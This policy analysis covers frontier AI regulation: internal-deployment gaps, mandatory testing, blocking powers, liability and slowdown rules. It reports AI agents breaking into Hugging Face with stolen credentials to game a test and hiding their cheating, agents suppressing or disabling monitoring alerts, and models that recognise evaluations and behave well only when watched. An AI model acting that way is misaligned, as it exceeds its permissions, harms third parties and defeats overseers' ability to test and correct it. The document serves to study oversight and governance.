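| Trigger | Training with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Same, for models in New York | Same, for models in Illinois | Placing a model on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations |
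| Is loss of control named? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the code |
| Is internal deployment covered? | Partly: framework and regular summaries | Partly: same as California | Partly: same, plus an annual audit | Partly, mainly for models intended for the market |
| Who can stop a model? | Nobody under this law | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds | The Commission can seek its withdrawal from the market |
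| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Models that stay inside the company

Much of this regulation still applies only once a company releases a model. All three state laws define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and they require a developer to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. Developers send the summaries about internal use to a state agency, and these are exempt from public records laws. The public may therefore learn nothing about the risks of a model that a company uses only internally.

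The EU gap is wider. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital also exempts a company's use of its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are unaffected. A regulator could argue that a model which designs the next commercial model is essential to that product, but the company could reasonably disagree. The code requires developers to consider risks during development if they plan to sell the model, but a developer that never plans to sell it may have no duties at all.

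Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) worry most about these models in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a November paper from Apollo Research. Apollo had predicted in 2025 that internally deployed systems would pose the highest risk of loss of control. "Handoff" is their term for the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents. The agents first do the work, such as writing code and preparing training data. Then they review other agents' work, and eventually they decide which experiments to run and which models to deploy.

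Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which each misaligned model passes its flaw to a more capable successor. In the earlier breakdown, M would rise with each generation, and E would also rise because people would be checking less of the work.

People already check very little of what AI agents do inside Anthropic. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those, so human safety reviewers see about one transcript in a million, or fewer. Most transcripts are presumably mundane, and automated monitors have already screened them, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds. The number of serious problems that both the monitors and the reviewers miss matters more, but Pistillo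 and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers that would measure this.

Existing law doesn't require companies to disclose these numbers. A developer could send California a summary of its internal risks without saying how much of its research is led by AI agents or how often people overrule them. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standard for such measurements, which companies could then include in the reports state laws already require. California's Government Operations Agency has also recommended mandatory reporting on how far AI research is automated.

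Better disclosure would still be slow compared with how fast AI systems act. In one incident that OpenAI reported, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but another two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped. California's 15-day reporting deadline is more than 100 times as long as that whole incident. A report can help a government write better rules or prepare for the next incident, but the company still has to contain the current one.

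### Military and government systems

The second gap is that the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. Because the use must be exclusive, a company that sells the same model to a defence ministry and to the public is still subject to the Act in its civilian business. A separate model built only for the ministry would fall outside the Act.

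All three state laws similarly exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. In New York and Illinois, only a "person" can be a frontier developer, and the laws define that term by listing individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental bodies. A federal laboratory that trained its own frontier model would apparently not qualify.

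There are legal reasons for leaving government systems out of rules on commercial AI. American states have little power to regulate the federal government, and EU members have kept responsibility for their own national security. Governments may also have strict internal rules. But a defence ministry's model could be misaligned just as a company's could, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to notice.

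The exclusion matters less while private companies build the most capable models and sell them to civilians. It would matter much more under government-led development, because the most capable models could then be exempt from these laws. Some critics also argue that states would race with each other while restricting everyone else.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that developers' own policies currently fill the gap. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Fortune, 2026). Another developer could choose not to adopt such a policy.

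### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 incident is a good test of these rules because AI agents behaved dangerously without any customer, public release or human attacker. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

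Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August investigation that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Either explanation fits the reward-seeking behaviour that researchers have produced in experiments. Hugging Face said that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

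SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time. Duties tied to a model's release were of little use, since the behaviour arose during an evaluation. But OpenAI still had to follow its own published framework, including any promises about internal use and models that circumvent oversight. SB 53 does not define "internal use", so a company might argue that testing a model does not count as using it. That argument would be fairly weak, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk also covers development.

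It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either here. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the known damage was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

That leaves incidents in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating might qualify. There is an exception for evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but it may not cover a test of hacking skill. The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and whether it did is open to dispute. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovery to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Such reports are confidential, so the public might not know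 whether it did.

The law covered the right danger, but its reporting threshold was so high that a serious warning might not meet it. That is a weakness when the risk may be irreversible. A lower threshold would produce more reports of trivial incidents, but a regulator could sort through those more easily than it could reconstruct an incident that was never reported.

Even a perfect report would not have stopped the attack, because the decisions that mattered came earlier, when OpenAI chose how to isolate the agents, what credentials and network connections they could reach, and how closely to watch them. SB 53 influences these choices only through the company's own framework and the threat of a penalty.

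### California's lawsuit

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) also says the case is based on the lack of safeguards.

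According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and the complaint's use of "lost control" probably includes events that operators quickly reversed. Still, if the figures are correct, the gap supports ARI's worry that regulators would depend on what companies choose to reveal, since it came to light through an investigation that began after a very public failure.

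The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Pistillo and colleagues lend some support to the first point by describing a series of incidents in 2026 that involved all the leading AI companies and all began in internal deployment. But even if the problem is common across the industry, it could still result from inadequate precautions.

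The claims that Xinhua describes rest on older, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public-nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community. A violation of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, so SB 53 might still have a role. The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. It also seeks restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices.

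Bonta's more important request is for binding court orders that would end those practices and, as Boone notes, make OpenAI change how it operates. Such orders could give the state some of the power that SB 53 leaves out, including a say over how a company runs internal tests. But the state filed its suit almost four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, and the court still has to decide whether the allegations are true and what remedy is justified. A lawsuit can make companies more careful in future, which would lower E, but it is far too slow to contain a system that is already escaping.

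### Federal action

The federal government acted much faster in June, although over a different danger. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June after the Commerce Department barred the company from giving foreigners access to them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and that a US official confirmed it. Anthropic went further than the order and shut off both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

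The government's concern was misuse. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that, according to Anthropic, the concern related to a possible way to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. By 1 July Anthropic had restored the models, according to Fortune.

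The episode shows that the federal government can get a released model off the market within hours, even without a law written for the purpose. But similar action might not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in a few weeks later. The June order restricted who could use two known models, and officials may not know about a model that American employees are running in a private evaluation. Export controls might make such work harder by excluding foreign staff, but they are a clumsy way to make it safer.

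They also give a government wide discretion. An official who can act quickly on secret evidence may prevent a disaster or interrupt a useful product for weak reasons. The earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon makes it harder for the public to trust that safety was the only motive, though nothing in these reports establishes another.

Other federal measures have been voluntary. In June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. On 29 September companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are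 due by 31 January 2027.

This timetable is much faster than that of Illinois, where mandatory audits begin in 2028. The Accord could also reach internal deployment if the standards cover it and auditors can see the relevant systems. However, companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they may be choosing them before they know exactly what the auditors will check. The Accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and political pressure, but not a penalty like the one in the Illinois law. Bollinger and colleagues make the same criticism of ethics guidelines, which are also voluntary.

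Two bills in Congress would address the government's lack of power to order a stop. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would give emergency authority to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the second bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the break-in. Either power would work only if officials learned of an emergency in time. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies report how long their staff take to review and fix flagged problems, because a sudden increase in that time could warn the government that human reviewers were falling behind. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 transcripts a week, an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take almost two years to review, although the company could presumably move faster in an emergency.

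## Would mandatory testing stop a misaligned model?

The power to stop a model is useful only if officials know which models to stop. The usual proposal is to test every frontier model and let a government block those that fail. This would probably catch careless developers and models that misbehave openly. It would be much less reliable against a capable model that recognises when it is being tested, because such a model could pass while keeping aims its developer never intended.

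### How approval would work

Approval begins with the developer. The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes a scheme for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending threshold would cover a rich company with no product on sale, which the revenue thresholds in state law would miss. Every six months, each company would publish a report on four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

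By November, Anthropic's chief executive had proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. This is a big change from six-monthly reports, because a company could finish a model and put it to work on its successor between two reports.

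Under the June framework, an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would then read its unredacted risk report, try out its most capable models, question its staff and publish a review. Companies might choose lenient evaluators, so Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Amodei's second principle would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. His third would require every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, who would verify that its safety practices work as described.

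The last step is a power to block, for which the June framework gives legislators several options. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from deploying further models or, in extreme cases, restrict access to a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first. They could also let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk.

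That last safeguard has a serious weakness. If a qualified evaluator did everything properly and still missed a model's misalignment, the agency could not act on its own doubts.

According to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Amodei's November version also extends the blocking power to internal training and deployment. A government could then stop a dangerous model even if no customer would ever use it. Existing statutes do not clearly allow this.

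### Evaluators inside the company

Some independent evaluation is already happening voluntarily. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR in October, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

The value of such arrangements depends heavily on their terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture, which announced a commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, may not meet the last condition. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least quarterly,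 and a clear route for escalating concerns. It says assessments should cover at least how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned.

OpenAI has not gone as far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can access. Apollo is allowed to explain those limits publicly, so readers can judge how far to rely on its findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

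Embedded evaluators would have had a better chance than anyone else outside OpenAI of preventing the Hugging Face break-in, because they could have checked the agents' network access and credentials weeks earlier. But six people can read very little of what thousands of agents do. They would mostly check whether the company's own monitors work, and they could only give warnings unless they had the power to stop anything.

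### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a plan for legislation published a week before Anthropic's, would leave the final decision on release with the developer. The most capable models would have to undergo evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

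| | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November | OpenAI, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is an assessment due? | Every six months, and at major releases | When training or internal deployment starts | Before public release, and periodically |
| Who tests from outside? | A qualified independent evaluator | Government or licensed organisations, plus embedded evaluators | CAISI, plus certified assessors |
| Can the government block release? | Yes, under several optional designs | Yes | No |
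| Can it block internal use? | Not explicitly | Yes | No |

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that because of the deadline, the requirement can be only as effective as CAISI's staffing allows. If five companies each planned to release a model in the same month and CAISI could evaluate only two, the other three could be released unexamined. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

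OpenAI's design still has some advantages. A public warning from a respected evaluator could put off customers and investors, and a body that cannot block anything is less tempting to lobby. OpenAI would also have assessors periodically examine highly capable internal deployments. But a company that believed a rival was about to overtake it could ignore the warning.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Amodei. In a post of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that progress beyond successive capability thresholds "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Deutscher (2026), *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). That position seems inconsistent with releasing a model because an evaluator ran out of time.

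### The comparison with aviation

The usual precedent for letting the government block AI models is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that frontier models, like airplanes, should undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that don't meet high safety standards.

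Aircraft certification works largely because engineers know how planes fail and how often. FAA rules require any failure that would be catastrophic for an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which the agency's guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers check this by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the figures, not by flying a prototype for a billion hours. If two hydraulic systems each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

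An equivalent for misalignment would need a list of the ways a model can acquire or act on a wrong aim, a measured rate for each, and safeguards that fail independently. Khan notes that loss of control has no accepted measurement. The safeguards may not fail independently either, because a company may use one copy of a model to monitor another, and the same flaw could affect both.

The nearest thing to a list is in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo is concerned with subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls. It wants developers to be able to make four claims with confidence:

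- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it during internal deployment;
- monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

An evaluator could check most of these claims only from inside the company. They also don't include rates. The third claim is only as reliable as the fourth, because "never attempted" in practice means that nobody noticed an attempt.

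Testing alone can't easily establish how often a model misbehaves. Suppose evaluators run 10,000 independent tests and see no misbehaviour. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three in 10,000. A company whose agents complete 300,000 tasks a day could still have up to 90 incidents daily. Even that limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in real use as in the tests.

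Flight software is a closer parallel from aviation. Regulators normally examine how the developer wrote it instead of assigning it a failure rate, and for the most critical software they expect the developer to trace the code back to written requirements. Rules on how companies train and monitor models could work similarly, and Apollo's first claim is of this kind. But nobody can trace the billions of numbers in a neural network back to a list of requirements.

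Certification can also fail with machines that engineers understand well. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and Boeing redesigned the system. Aviation became safe partly because regulators and manufacturers learned from crashes like these, but an irreversible loss of control of AI would leave no opportunity to correct the mistake.

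Amodei accepts that the comparison has limits. He writes that the most powerful systems may soon look less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, which he says might call for tougher rules.

### When a model recognises the test

An AI model, unlike an aircraft wing, may behave differently when it is being inspected. Apollo Research lists "evaluation awareness" among the main limits of testing a finished model, and its work with OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. This matters even if a model has no elaborate plan, because a reward-seeking model may behave well only when it detects a grader.

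A test can become much less effective if misaligned models recognise it. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of models are misaligned, and that the test fails 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it and 10% of aligned models. A misaligned model that recognises the test behaves exactly like an aligned one, so its chance of failing drops from 90% to 10%.

| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it fails | Chance that a model which passes is misaligned |
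|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 2.7% |
| Half the time | 50% | 12.2% |
| Always | 10% | 20% |

In the last row, passing the test leaves the chance of misalignment at 20%. Failing it wouldn't change that chance either, because aligned and misaligned models fail equally often.

A developer whose model fails a mandatory test will probably retrain it and submit it again. This works if the retraining fixes the model's underlying aim. But if it only teaches the model to recognize the test, passing the retest is weaker evidence of alignment than passing the first time would have been.

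Evaluators can improve their tests by making them more realistic, studying what happens inside the model, or reading records of ordinary work in which the model has no particular reason to expect a test. The use of such records is another argument for embedding evaluators, since a developer's real records are much harder to fake than a staged scenario. But evaluators would also have to know how often their methods miss a misaligned model, which is hard to measure without models already known to be misaligned. Researchers can train such models deliberately, though these may differ from models that become misaligned by accident.

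How good a test has to be depends on the cost of its mistakes. A false alarm holds back a safe model, which delays useful products and research and may let a less careful rival catch up. A false pass lets a misaligned model through. If H is the expected harm from a false pass, D is the cost of a false alarm and p is the chance that the model is misaligned, blocking the model is the better choice when:

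p × H > (1 − p) × D

If approving a misaligned model does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking an aligned one, the government should block any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being misaligned. In the table, even a model that passes a test it doesn't recognise has a 2.7% chance of being misaligned, so the government should block it too.

For a pass to lower the probability that a model is misaligned from 20% to 0.1%, an aligned model would have to be about 250 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one. With the test in the table, it is nine times as likely. Three independent tests of that quality would be enough, since 9 × 9 × 9 is 729, but about 27% of aligned models would fail at least one of them. A model that recognises one test may well recognise all three, in which case the extra tests add little.

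The ratio of 1,000 is disputable. It would be lower if developers could reliably catch a misaligned model after a false pass. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title as Amodei's essay, lists containment and shutdown infrastructure as a promising direction but says that plans for resilience to loss of control are less developed than those for biological and cyber threats. The ratio would also be lower if a false alarm let a developer with worse safeguards take the lead, because delay would then carry its own catastrophic risk.

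### Should a safety verdict set the pace?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts the need for risk assessment but opposes using it as the main way to slow AI development now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises schemes in which a company must halt development unless its safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe, convinces outside auditors.

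Westover's more fundamental objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on controversial judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed hard to continue. Westover thinks companies would probably carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval. Vague standards would also leave room for favouritism.

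Even if a test could perfectly predict whether a deployment would cause harm, other dangers would remain. If a company has weak security, someone could steal its methods and build the dangerous model elsewhere. Westover also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. A late halt would leave little time to reach an agreement with other countries. Companies might also avoid tests that could produce evidence against them.

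Westover would rather start with fixed limits, such as a long waiting period or a compute cap, that apply without anyone having to prove that a particular model is dangerous. In Westover's view, the July break-in and security failures at AI companies are already enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

The argument is strong against a scheme that tests only finished models, but weaker against Amodei's November version, which includes security in the risk assessment and covers internal training. Fixed limits also require contested judgements. The right length for a waiting period, for example, depends on how dangerous AI is. The advantage of fixed limits is that legislators make this judgement once, in public, and companies can't reopen it for every model.

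Lifland, also at the AI Futures Project, nevertheless supports all three of Amodei's principles on assessment, testing and embedded evaluators. He also supports the blocking power, despite "many huge problems" with it, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest. A company keeps much of the profit from a risky model but bears only a small part of the harm if people lose control of it, so its judgement is likely to be biased even when its staff are sincere.

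Lifland and Westover can both be right if a blocking power is a backstop for obvious danger and some other rule sets the general pace. The backstop's usefulness then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the listed-violations option in Anthropic's June framework, the agency can block a model only after a procedural failure or a finding of significant risk, so a model with inconclusive results goes ahead. Altman and Brockman's wording would stop the same model until its developer demonstrated adequate safeguards. With tests as weak as today's, many results will be inconclusive, so the burden of proof could matter more than the tests.

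### Could liability do the job instead?

Under legal liability, a regulator would not need to judge a model in advance. If a developer knows it will have to pay for the damage its models cause, it has a reason to prevent that damage, and it usually knows more about its models than any official.

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a $500 billion accident from 3% to 2%. The precaution reduces the expected damage by $5 billion, so a company that would have to pay for all the damage should take it. But a company with only $50 billion in assets can't lose more than that. The $2 billion precaution would save this company only $500 million in expected losses, so the company has a financial reason to take the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

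The threat of a lawsuit protects far less against loss of control than against smaller harms. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, 10 million deaths would amount to $100 trillion, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. No company or insurer could pay that. If the result were extinction or a permanent AI takeover, no lawsuit would be possible.

Legislators could partly fix this by requiring insurance, which would give an insurer its own reasons to check on the developer, or by letting courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been much worse. Extra damages would make companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, and they might apply to cases like the Hugging Face break-in. But a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster, and safety evaluators struggle to measure the same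 thing.

Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability is not enough alone because "the incentives do not line up". OpenAI's proposal also rejects blanket protection from liability, but Khan calls this the hardest part of the plan to define because OpenAI gives a single principle and no workable standard.

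If regulation required tests and evaluators' reports to be published, courts would have a clearer idea of what careful developers do, and it would be easier to prove that a company ignored a warning.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Congress can almost certainly regulate frontier developers under its power over interstate commerce, as it regulates airlines and drug companies. The main obstacles to licensing come from the Bill of Rights.

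Under the First Amendment, courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires government permission before someone speaks. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that a licensing scheme for exporting it was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

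It is unsettled whether the same protection covers a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. People don't read weights to learn ideas, and a court might well treat running a model as conduct rather than speech. A ban on training or internally using a dangerous model would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing its weights, and much easier than a ban on publishing a research paper.

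The procedure for blocking a release would matter too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and to prove its case there. Anthropic's option of making the agency sue would fit that precedent fairly well. But if courts decided that releasing a model is speech, a scheme that makes developers prove safety would not fit well. The Constitution could then require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, using tests that often can't show this.

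Compulsory embedded evaluators also raise a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, with exceptions for a few closely regulated industries. Having evaluators work inside a company every day under a legal mandate is close to a permanent inspection, so Congress might have to make their access a condition of a licence. Trade secrets can also count as property, so a government that disclosed a developer's methods might owe the developer compensation.

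Classifying dangerous AI research would be harder still. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A private company's discovery would not normally qualify. Congress made an exception for nuclear weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts certain design information no matter who produces it. In 1979 the government sued under that law to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on whether the restriction was constitutional. A similar law for AI would face the same constitutional doubt. It would also make outside testing more difficult, because evaluators would need security clearances and could publish much less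 of what they found.

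## How much time would a slowdown rule buy?

Fixed limits on the speed of AI development don't require judging whether each model is safe. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't specify the tools. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded a week later with four options in *How to pace the US frontier*, and Amodei has since proposed a rule of his own. Published estimates of the delay from such measures range from a few days to about a year.

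### Three ways to slow AI research

Progress in AI depends on human researchers, AI models that do research, and computing power for experiments and training. A slowdown rule restricts one or more of these.

Amodei's November proposal includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Wang, 2026) suggests how to write such a rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. It could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, initially 10 and possibly rising to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was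 already causing damage.

In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a much longer wait, under which companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They argue that this would also delay when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) would require the public to have had access to a model for at least 90 days before it helps build the next one. This would give outsiders a chance to find problems the company missed. But the company would have to release the model to everyone before relying on it internally, which could increase misuse and give rivals something to copy.

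In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a compute cap, under which a developer could use no more than a fixed share of its computing power to improve capabilities. Their main example is 15%. Their hypothetical company uses 64% of its computing power for this work and 19% to serve customers. A 15% cap would force it to cut capabilities research by about three-quarters, but it could earn money by using the spare chips to serve more customers. This makes a cap cheaper for companies than leaving the chips idle.

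Enforcing the cap depends on accurate records of how developers use their chips. Under the proposal, a developer would log every job, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work might really be using 21%.

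A waiting period needs similar records. A company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers (Lifland 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

The third measure, postponing a training run, is the simplest. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by six weeks. Its other research would continue, so the company could use those weeks to improve the methods and data for the run. The resulting model may be better than one trained six weeks earlier, which would cancel much of the delay.

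### Why a 60-day wait doesn't cause a 60-day delay

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the previous model and lose only the extra speed the new model would have given them. But this loss recurs with every new generation, so the total delay can be longer or shorter than one waiting period.

Suppose a company needs eight months to build a new model with the help of its current one, and each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a rule, the second new model takes four months, the third takes two and the fourth takes one. Now suppose the law makes the company wait two months before using each new model for research. The company still finishes the first new model in month 8. For the next two months it works at the old speed and completes a quarter of the work on the second. It then switches to the first new model and finishes the rest in three months, so the second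 model takes five months instead of four.

| New model | Finished without the rule | Finished with a two-month wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 8 | None |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| Third | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |

Each two-month wait costs one month here because the company works at half the speed it could have reached. More generally:

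delay from one wait = length of the wait × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed)

If each model made research only 25% faster, a two-month wait would set research back by about 12 days. So waiting periods have little effect while AI contributes little to research, and a larger effect as AI does more of it. In the table, the rule adds a quarter to the time needed for the second model, but it doubles the time needed for the fourth, from one month to two. This is why Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

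### What the models predict

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposal and of Anthropic's voluntary measures. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model of AI takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

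| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
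| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% compute cap | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

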